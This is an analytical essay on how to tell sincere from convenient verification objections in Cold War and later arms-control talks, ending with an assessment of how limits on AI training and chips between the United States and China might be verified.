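Open Skies had no serious verification problem, since each side would almost certainly notice if the other refused to let an aircraft in. CNA attributes its failure partly to both sides' interest in propaganda and partly to an unequal exchange. The Soviet Union already knew where most American bases were, so it would have given away more military information than it received. Moscow's refusal of this verifiable measure is more simply explained by dislike of the terms than by a wish for no agreement at all.

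By 1957 the United States was publicly seeking a production cut-off. According to a newspaper report, *U.S. Policy on Arms Cuts*, Dulles said on 25 June that the American plan made any suspension of nuclear tests depend on one. Proposing a cut-off seems consistent with the accounting gap being the main American difficulty, but it is weak evidence of good faith if American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse for a different reason. The historian Marc Trachtenberg writes in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that these officials knew a cut-off would lock in American nuclear superiority.

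A one-sided offer is some evidence that the proposer wanted no deal, but it is not proof, because a government can want an agreement that favours it and be disappointed when the other side says no. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have often pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage in the same negotiation. Its example is the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences, which was signed, so seeking advantage does not rule out reaching an agreement.

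### Sincerity, distrust and divided departments

Trachtenberg agrees with Evangelista that Washington had little interest in terms Moscow might accept, but for a different reason. American defence policy assumed that in a war the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, destroying enough of the Soviet force to prevent a massive reply. That strategy required a large lead over the Soviet Union. He argues that Moscow would never agree to give up its chance of catching up, so serious nuclear arms control was out of reach throughout Eisenhower's presidency, and the US government went through a "charade" to avoid offending world opinion.

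Trachtenberg's argument about strategy is stronger than his argument about motives. He cites the meetings of January and February 1955 as evidence that Dulles regarded arms control as public relations, but in January Dulles warned the group not to let its desire for propaganda draw it away from a realistic attitude. Dulles's private remarks a year later support Trachtenberg better. Trachtenberg recommends Charles Appleby's 1987 dissertation as the best study of the subject, though it takes Eisenhower's arms control policy much more seriously than he does. Its subtitle, "A Balance of Risks", is close to how Eisenhower and Dulles often talked about the problem.

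David Tal, an Israeli historian, is harder to classify. In *The American Nuclear Disarmament Dilemma, 1945-1963*, Tal (2008) describes leaders who negotiated under political pressure although they thought success would harm their countries. That is close to Deadlock. In an earlier article, *Eisenhower's disarmament dilemma*, he attributes the preference for no deal to a considered belief about war. Eisenhower, he writes, thought that nuclear weapons were the best guarantee against a world war, that the real danger was a closed and expansionist Soviet regime, and that only a dramatic change in that regime would make the weapons unnecessary.

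On this reading, Eisenhower sincerely wanted peace but did not want nuclear disarmament in 1955, so evidence of his sincerity does not refute Evangelista. But the reading is hard to reconcile with his February offer to accept foolproof abolition, which set no condition about the Soviet regime. He may have thought the offer was safe to make. Or he may have relied on nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union might have them, but preferred a world in which neither country did. That preference would be consistent with his belief that American industry would be decisive in a non-nuclear war.

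Tal also describes a split between officials in *The Secretary of State versus the Secretary of Peace* (2006). He says that Dulles took an "all or nothing" approach and saw Open Skies mainly as propaganda, while Stassen wanted to make progress through compromise. Stassen lost the contest and had to resign, but American policy later moved toward his position. The contrast is too simple for 1955 and early 1956, when Dulles questioned the demand for a foolproof system and Stassen insisted on tens of thousands of inspectors.

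Eisenhower also became more willing to compromise. Tal (2008), in *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960*, describes a later proposal for a limited inspection zone in Central Europe and the Arctic, which West Germany and France blocked. By then, Tal argues, Eisenhower was ready to make concessions to make American proposals more acceptable to Moscow. The Soviet regime had not changed dramatically, though. Whatever Eisenhower thought of abolition, he did not prefer the arms race to every possible agreement.

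Other scholars put more weight on mistrust. Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, writes that when people saw the Cold War as a struggle between incompatible ways of life, it was "unthinkable" that the two powers might have common interests. In the example above, mistrust raises p, and a mistrustful government refuses treaties it would otherwise want. It should become more willing to sign when the other side does something reassuring.

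A list the Joint Chiefs drew up in June 1954 offers a rough way to check whether they wanted no deal at all. It named eight actions that would show a basic change in Soviet attitudes, and the Chiefs said that even some of them might be enough. The actions included freeing German and Japanese prisoners, releasing Eastern Europe and showing willingness to conclude peace treaties with Germany and Austria. Only one, removing the Iron Curtain and letting foreigners travel normally, would have directly helped inspectors. Moscow signed the Austrian treaty in May 1955, but the Joint Chiefs still assumed Soviet bad faith in June. This does not prove that their distrust could not change, since Moscow had met only half of one condition out of eight. But several of the other conditions would have meant giving up the Soviet position in Europe, which Moscow was not going to do for a disarmament treaty.

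### When each reason is enough

So far the example has compared a government that only doubts inspection with one that does not want disarmament, but a government can have both reasons for refusing. The table shows what a government decides when each reason is present or absent. The arms race is again worth 1, and being cheated −5.

| Value of disarmament | Chance of being cheated | Value of accepting | Decision |
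|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.15 | Refuse |

The refusal in the last row is overdetermined. The government values disarmament too little to accept a deal even if engineers solved the inspection problem, and the risk of being cheated would lead it to refuse even if a new leader valued disarmament at 3. It would accept only if both things changed.

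The usual way to test whether something caused a decision is to ask whether the decision would have been different without it. Here that test gives the odd result that neither the doubt about verification nor the wish for no deal mattered, because the government would have refused with either one alone. A critic who says the government would have refused even without the doubt and a defender who says the doubt was enough to justify refusing can both be right.

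A government can have more than one reason to refuse a deal even if each of its officials has only one. Suppose that Eisenhower would have refused abolition only because nobody could verify it, and the Joint Chiefs only because they would not make a treaty with Moscow. If either could have stopped the treaty, a perfect inspection system would have won over Eisenhower, but the Joint Chiefs would still have blocked it. If Eisenhower could have overruled the Joint Chiefs, his doubt about verification decided the government's position.

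The evidence is mixed. Eisenhower made the major decisions on arms control, according to the U.S. State Department editors whose volume contains most of these papers. The Council had overruled the Joint Chiefs in August 1954, but only to keep exploring an agreement, which is much easier than signing one. In January 1956, with the Joint Chiefs opposed and Dulles unconvinced, Eisenhower would not give even conditional approval to Stassen's far more modest plan. An abolition treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where the Joint Chiefs could have testified against it.

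## Signs of a real or a convenient barrier, tested on later arms talks

Historians can read the secret papers of 1955, but a diplomat in the middle of a negotiation cannot read the other side's. To judge whether a doubt about verification is honest, the diplomat needs signs that appear while the talks are still going on. The best signs are those that a government with only an excuse would find expensive to imitate. An observer can ask six questions:

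1. Did the government record the doubt before the other side made its concession? An excuse invented in response to an offer has no earlier history.
2. Do experts with nothing to gain from a refusal share the doubt?
3. Does the government say what inspection would satisfy it? If it names its terms, the other side may accept them.
4. Does it pay for research that might remove the barrier?
5. Does it look for narrower agreements that avoid the barrier?
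6. What does it do once the other side meets its demand? It can accept, drop the demand or raise a new objection.

In the four negotiations below, the United States was the government that doubted whether compliance could be verified. Only the first two ended in treaties.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the air were easy to police because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris. A deep underground test releases no debris, so the only evidence at a distance is a tremor that can look like a small earthquake. Scientists had very little data on such tremors when Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in July 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion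 had taken place by then, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT).

American officials had written down their doubts before the meeting. That spring, Lay circulated a secret report by a group under Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958). The group estimated that even with dozens of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and China, about 300 tremors a year as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would remain unexplained. At five kilotons the number was about 35. Bethe and Harold Brown, a weapons physicist, added that a government might weaken the signal tenfold by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity.

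In August the Geneva experts agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 percent of tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet side expected 20 such cases a year and the American side 100.

In January 1959 the American delegation said that new tests in Nevada had changed these figures, and that the network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 tremors a year in the Soviet Union and China could not be distinguished from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that testing in an underground cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegates were outraged, and asked why a government that wanted a treaty was spending money on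 ways to evade it.

The secret report shows that both doubts predated Moscow's agreement to a control system, although to anyone following the talks Washington seemed to be finding new objections afterward. But the estimates had grown greatly since the spring of 1958, and Romney's turned out to be wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, it was apparent by the early 1970s that the true number of indistinguishable tremors at five kilotons was about zero.

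Part of the mistake was in the formula for converting the size of a tremor into the size of a bomb. Romney apparently used:

magnitude = 3.9 + (2/3) × log₁₀(kilotons)

By this formula a tremor of magnitude 4.75 meant an explosion of about 19 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, seismologists later found:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(kilotons)

An explosion of only 2.5 kilotons produced the same tremor there, because the rock was different. Seismic stations could therefore detect much smaller Soviet tests than American officials believed.

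Independent experts shared the basic doubt at the time. A panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner thought a cavity would weaken the signal about tenfold, far less than Latter's figure but still enough to matter. The Soviet scientists conceded that Latter's theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. In 1961, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* gave Kennedy's disarmament adviser the findings of another panel, which included Bethe and several weapons scientists. The panel agreed that there was no known way to identify an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic signal alone. General Loper, who had raised the accounting problem in January 1955, accepted the panel's technical chapters but not its chapter on the military effects of a ban.

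The experts were sincere, but they lacked a reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes. They relied on whether the ground first moved up or down, which is often impossible to tell from a noisy record. From 1963 on, seismologists established that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of the same strength. By the late 1960s they could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted to in 1963.

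The panel's cost estimates also made muffled tests look less attractive than Latter's theory had. A series of 50-kiloton tests in a cavity 400 feet across would cost roughly $7 million a shot, three to five times the normal price, and take two to five years to prepare. By 1965, an American project to try out the method had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to dig a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons.

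### Paying for research, and bargaining over inspections

Some officials had other reasons to oppose a ban. At a National Security Council meeting before the talks began, Strauss said a two-year test suspension would harm American weapons programmes. He then reported that two leading weapons scientists wanted several score inspection stations in the Soviet Union, whereas Stassen had proposed eight or twelve. His agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, also announced that instruments had detected the 1957 underground test from no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles.

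But the government also funded research to solve the problem. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and Congress provided money on that scale. The resulting programme, Project Vela, included a network of about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad. This is good but imperfect evidence of sincerity. The research could have invalidated the American argument, but Washington also wanted to learn about Soviet underground tests whether or not it signed a treaty.

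The research soon undermined the American position. In July 1962 the Defense Department released results suggesting detection was easier than it had thought. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, reportedly said on arriving in Geneva that stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. The same day his superiors told him the results had not led to a decision to give up the stations or reduce the number of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

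By then the dispute was largely about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the Soviet Union:

| Period | Western request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Late April 1963, by press reports | 30 over seven years | 2 or 3 at most |
| After the partial treaty | 7 | None |

An official history at the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) gives the last American and Soviet positions, and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a contemporary newspaper report from Papers Past, describes the seven-year offer.

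Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained where the earlier Western figures came from. The Americans wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors and expected 60 to 100 of these a year, which gave 12 to 20 inspections. By August 1962, however, research suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors a year of magnitude 4.75 or more. The same rule would then have given two or three inspections, the number Khrushchev offered that winter.

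The comparison is a little unfair to Washington, because its draft treaty now banned tests of every size, so smaller tremors would also have been suspicious. Dean also made the practical objection that if the West had only two or three inspections a year, it would always want to save one, and using the others would cause a great debate. Still, the American demand fell more slowly than the estimate that was supposed to justify it.

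The number did matter. Suppose there are 15 suspicious tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit. If the violator tests once a year, its chance of being caught at least once is:

1 − (1 − inspections / 15)^years

Over five years, three inspections a year give a 67 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven give a 96 percent chance. If inspectors recognise only half of the tests they visit, the chances fall to 41 and 74 percent. Fisk's panel thought nobody could put a number on the inspectors' success, so neither side could have calculated the right quota. The Soviet delegate did not try to, and when Dean asked him for scientific evidence that each country's own stations were enough, he replied that producing it would only prolong the discussion.

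Moscow objected that the inspectors would be spies. Khrushchev later wrote that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). He had some reason to worry, since the CIA's contributor to the secret 1958 report had called the extra intelligence from stations and mobile teams a "bonus".

Kennedy was willing to accept six or even five inspections. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs, however, thought that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could keep the country ahead in nuclear weapons. Better seismometers would not have removed that objection, and the Chiefs' opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate.

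### The treaty that left out underground tests

The three governments avoided the problem by banning only the tests they could already detect. Eisenhower proposed this in April 1959, and the United States and Britain submitted a draft treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected both offers, but in July 1963 he agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August, and it did not provide for any inspectors.

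American leaders' search for a narrower agreement suggests that they wanted some limit on testing. But the partial ban gave opponents of a full ban most of what they wanted. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept testing extensively underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

American governments kept using the verification argument after the science had improved. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume talks on a full test ban. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, by the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, disputed the administration's claim that small tests could escape detection. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) later argued that American officials had wrongly accused Moscow of breaking a 150-kiloton limit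 because they did not allow properly for the difference in rock between the Soviet and Nevada test sites. According to the formula for the Soviet site, a legal 150-kiloton test there would have produced the same tremor as a test of about 470 kilotons in Nevada.

Reagan's later refusal does not prove that Kennedy's doubts about verification were insincere, since Kennedy was not responsible for it. In 1963 those doubts were probably decisive for Kennedy and McNamara, but not for the Joint Chiefs.

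### Taking yes for an answer in 1987

The usual roles were reversed in the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on a treaty covering intermediate-range missiles, land-based nuclear weapons that could reach targets across Europe or Asia but not across an ocean. In March 1987 the American delegation demanded a permanent presence at Soviet sites and the right to inspect any suspect facility at short notice. An official explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* that the other side would have no right to refuse.

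The United States had been asking for on-site inspection for decades and had always met resistance, but this time Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. In April he offered Secretary of State George Shultz a system that went beyond what the United States was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the records.

In August President Reagan approved a scaled-back inspection proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the proposal dropped the demand for continuous inspection of Soviet missile production, assembly and maintenance plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites. According to Time, conservatives were outraged, and some supporters of arms control were disappointed that Washington had missed a chance to set a precedent.

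Some American officials may have made the demand only because they expected Moscow to reject it, and an observer that August could reasonably have concluded that this was the American motive. But Reagan signed the treaty in December, and the two countries went on to destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

One reason for the retreat was that the same rules would apply to both countries. American officials and companies did not want Soviet inspectors arriving unannounced at their own secret plants. An inspection system can work only if:

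least access needed to detect cheating ≤ most access a government will allow at its own sites

When Moscow agreed, Washington had to think seriously for the first time about how much access it could allow. It found that it had asked for more than that, and reduced its demand.

The treaty also became easier to verify that summer. An earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles, so inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. In July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban, which made any missile left after the deadline a violation.

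In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director told senators that the treaty did not rule out Moscow hiding a missile somewhere. The administration still considered the weaker verification system effective. It had thus asked for near-certainty while Moscow was refusing inspection and accepted less once it could have a treaty, but a government can exaggerate the verification it needs and still want an agreement.

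### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme after signing it. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and site visits. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

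Mahley said that the protocol would not catch or deter cheaters, and that it would endanger secret American defence work and companies' trade secrets. Giving inspectors more access, the usual way to meet the first objection, would have strengthened the second. Under the condition above, the United States was saying that it could not allow as much access as verification needed. It named no system of visits that would satisfy it.

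The technical doubt about verifying a ban on biological weapons was serious. Inspectors can try to account for uranium by comparing how much enters and leaves a plant, but they can't track bacteria this way because bacteria multiply. A culture that doubles every half hour grows about a million times larger in ten hours, so a government can destroy its stock and grow a new one from a small vial. The same equipment can also make either vaccines or weapons.

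Washington had also long held this view. In 1991, before the protocol talks began, George H. W. Bush's administration argued that nobody could effectively verify the convention. Government experts from many countries studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and found that none would be enough alone, but that some combinations could help. Their finding supports the American claim that inspectors could not be certain of catching a violator, though it does not show that the protocol would have been useless.

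Other signs were less favourable to Washington. Britain and several other countries had tested inspections at their own sites in the 1990s, but the United States made no comparable effort before rejecting the draft. In November 2001 it did propose narrower measures, such as national criminal laws and international investigations of suspicious outbreaks. But on the last day of that conference it also proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol, which would have prevented any later attempt to improve the text.

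In September 2001 the press revealed that US government scientists had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available parts, to see whether a terrorist could do so undetected. The project gave Washington another motive to keep inspectors away from its defence work. It also supported Washington's technical doubt, because a plant that small would be hard to find.

In December 2009 the Obama administration, which was much friendlier to arms control, also declined to revive the protocol talks. This makes it less likely that the administration that rejected the draft was only using doubts about verification as an excuse. But both administrations had the same laboratories and drug companies to protect, so their agreement does not show whether those interests or the doubts mattered more.

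### The cut-off treaty and the finding of 2004

In 1995, with American support, the members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to seek an "effectively verifiable" treaty on a production cut-off, the measure Bowie had suggested forty years earlier. Disputes over other subjects then delayed the talks. In August 2003 China removed one obstacle by easing its demands for parallel talks on weapons in space.

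On 29 July 2004 the American delegation announced that a policy review had found effective verification unrealistic. It said that inspections thorough enough to be useful would cost too much and could expose important secrets, and that even then Washington would not have high confidence in the results. The United States still wanted a treaty, but without international inspection. In May 2006 it submitted a draft under which each government would use its own satellites and other intelligence to monitor the others.

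The timing looks suspicious, because Washington had supported a verifiable treaty for about a decade and reversed itself a year after China's concession. But there was some new reason for doubt, since the world had learned in 2002 that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. Centrifuge plants like this one need far less space and electricity than the American plants of the 1950s.

Many independent experts disagreed with the finding. International inspectors were already monitoring enrichment plants in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany. In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent scientists and former officials, published a detailed scheme for extending such methods to a cut-off. Submarine fuel is one difficult case, because the American navy uses highly enriched uranium in its reactors and keeps the design of the fuel secret.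 Inspectors would need some way to confirm that none of this uranium was going into bombs.

In April 2009 President Obama announced that the United States would again seek a verifiable treaty. Secret plants were no easier to find than in 2004, and the navy still had secrets to protect, but the new administration was willing to accept more uncertainty and more foreign access.

The 2004 finding was therefore not purely technical, but it was probably not an excuse to keep producing bomb material either. The United States had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium for weapons in 1988, so a cut-off would have required little change. If the doubt was convenient, it was because it helped a government that wanted to keep inspectors out. A treaty without inspectors was less useful to other countries, and Washington made agreement harder by insisting on one.

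Pakistan blocked the start of talks on a fissile material cut-off after 2009, mainly because a cut-off would leave India with a larger stock. As a result, Obama never had to decide which American sites he would open to inspectors.

### How the signs performed

The table shows which way each sign pointed, given what is now known. "Real" means the evidence favours an honest doubt, and "convenient" means it favours an excuse.

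| Sign | Test ban | Missile treaty | Biological protocol | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early record of the doubt | Real | Real | Real | Convenient |
| Independent experts | Real, but they overestimated the problem | Real | Mixed | Mostly convenient |
| Stated terms | Real, but the numbers lagged behind the science | Real | Convenient | Convenient |
| Paid research | Real | Little bearing | Convenient | Unclear |
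| Narrower deals | Real, but they also suited opponents of a full ban | Little bearing | Mixed | Mixed |
| Response to a met demand | Moscow never met it | Looked convenient, but misled | No test | No test |

Only the missile talks clearly tested what seems the most decisive sign, how a government responds when its demand is met, and there the response was misleading for about four months. A better test is whether the government signs after dropping its demand or finds another reason to refuse.

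The early record reliably showed that officials had not just invented a doubt, but outsiders often could not see that record. Soviet delegates in 1959 could not have known that Bethe and Brown had written about muffled explosions the year before. Agreement among experts was visible at the time and correctly showed that the doubt about underground tests was sincere. It took about another decade of seismology to show how far the experts had overestimated the problem.

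Research spending and stated terms were the signs that took the least hindsight to judge, because budgets and negotiating positions are usually public. The governments eventually signed an agreement in the two negotiations where Washington said what inspection it wanted, but not in the two where it said that no acceptable inspection would work. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and George W. Bush's administration was responsible for both failures. It also withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences, so its general dislike of such agreements may explain the pattern just as well as its views on inspection do.

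## Claims that limits on AI cannot be verified

At the end of 2026 the United States and China were discussing limits on AI but had not agreed on any that an inspector could check. Researchers and AI companies were already arguing about whether inspectors could check such limits.

### Three summits and a proposed compact

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After their May meeting in Beijing, the Chinese government formally announced a dialogue on AI safety. Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which described the dialogue as vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. The two governments signed nothing at the May talks, Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according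 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but they did not settle on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

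These promises contain almost nothing to verify. Each side can tell whether the other answers the hotline, and the leaders have not defined what would break the guardrails. The summits therefore did not force either government to accept or refuse a specific limit, whereas the 10 May proposal forced Washington to do so in 1955.

Britain's proposal is slightly more definite. On 30 November its Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a compact under which people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. The compact would also keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement leaves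 open whether experts from one country could examine a laboratory in another.

Some of the firmest statements about verification have come from Anthropic, an American AI developer. In June it published a report calling for an international ability to slow AI development. It wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that there was no time to spend decades building inspection systems, as governments had done for nuclear missiles. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agreed with the warning but noted that the company's discussion of the problem never used the word "China". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI only as part of a verifiable global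 freeze that included China.

Others think inspection could begin now. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that human inspectors inside the laboratories could verify a slowdown without any new technology. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

### What an inspector could see

Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training also requires buildings and electricity, but the finished weights are just a computer file. How well an inspector can check a limit depends mostly on whether it applies to the chips or to the file.

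| What a treaty might limit | What an inspector could observe | How a government might cheat | Closest equivalent in 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, power use, buildings, network traffic | Spread the run over many small sites | Reactors and enrichment plants |
| Large-scale use of models | Chips, and with more access the work they do | Disguise the work as something permitted | Bombers and airfields |
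| Existing weights and copies | Almost nothing | Keep a copy | Old stocks of fissile material |
| Research methods | Staff, records and experiments | Work in a secret laboratory | Knowledge of bomb design |
| AI in weapons | The weapon, but hardly its software | Change the software after the inspection | None |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Churchill used his dispatch box to show that plutonium, too, takes up little space. But inspectors looking for missing plutonium could at least compare how much a country had made with how much it had left. They can't do this for weights, because anyone with the file can make as many copies as they like. In this respect weights are more like the bacteria that made the biological weapons ban so hard to verify.

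Destroying every known copy of a model would not remove the knowledge either. A developer can train a new model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and engineers remember how they built the original. An inspector could therefore never certify that a country had given up an existing model, and better technology is unlikely to change that.

A hidden copy of an AI model needs chips to run, much as a hidden bomb needs an aircraft to deliver it. Monitoring chips under a treaty could therefore limit the damage, although a few chips might be enough for a single cyberattack.

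*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft plan for a coalition led by the United States and China, mostly avoids the problem. It would limit the size of future training runs and restrict dangerous research but preserve access to current AI applications. This resembles the production cut-off that Robert Bowie suggested in January 1955.

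### Counting chips and their hours

The draft agreement measures the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes:

calculations = chips × calculations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of this capacity. In 100 days, a data centre with 5,000 of these chips would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. If a treaty set the limit at 10²⁶, it would take six such data centres working together to exceed it in that time.

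This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors could track them from the factory. Governments could also start simple inspections immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

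A more advanced method would have each chip report its own location. Servers around the world would send it messages and time the replies, since a distant chip cannot answer as quickly as a near one. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of its work. Inspectors would then repeat some of the declared jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. The inspected data centre would pass if its unexplained computing time was too short for a forbidden training run.

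This leaves an accounting gap much like the one for plutonium. If a country has 2 million of these chips and inspectors can account for 98 percent of the chips' working time, the other 2 percent equals the work of 40,000 chips. In 100 days, that many chips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is over the limit. Inspectors would have to account for about 98.6 percent to rule out a violation, or 99.3 percent if the country had twice as many chips or the cheater was willing to take 200 days.

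Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in some ways. They use a lot of power, and they become outdated, whereas plutonium from 1949 can still go into a new bomb. Choussat and Khoja think that production and sales records would let both governments confidently measure how many chips exist. That may be too optimistic for chips already sold, since smugglers do not report their sales.

Inspectors could also make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger amount of data that chips in different groups exchange during training. This setup would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

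Even perfect accounting would not stop progress below the limit. If better methods halved the calculations needed to train a given model each year, after three years a run one-eighth the size of the limit could produce a model that once required a run at the limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that some models can gain new abilities by doing more calculations when answering a question, without another training run. He concludes that a treaty would have to change what it monitors as the technology changes. This is a good objection to a fixed limit, but it concerns whether the limit works, and a government could raise it even if it knew everyone was complying.

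### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Method | What it would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Governments may not trust the chip makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
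| Devices on network cables | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Accomplices may lie well |
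| National intelligence | Any violation spies can find | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The verification methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

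Several imperfect methods can be much better than one. If each missed half of all violations and they failed independently, the three that rely on people would together miss one violation in eight, and all six would miss one in 64. But a government that used a small, loyal team to avoid whistleblowers would probably also be harder to catch through interviews, so the real chance of missing a violation could be considerably higher.

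In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train models across many small sites almost as efficiently as in one place, and that intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that inspectors must not see.

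Choussat and Khoja reach a different answer because they would accept much less secrecy. Under their plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read internal messages, work logs and code, but not change anything. The companies already record much of this for their own use. Choussat and Khoja think governments would lose little, because spies can steal AI companies' secrets anyway.

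The plan for verifying limits on AI is strongest for known laboratories. Inspectors who could read a company's records and talk to its engineers would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden project. To find a secret laboratory, they would have to rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity use. The Soviet plan of 1955 had a similar gap, since it gave inspectors access only to places the treaty put under control.

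Much of the argument over AI verification is about how much access inspectors get, as it was in the missile talks of 1987. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with more access can often do without the missing technology. A government that says its rival's AI development is impossible to verify may really be objecting to having the rival's inspectors in its own laboratories.

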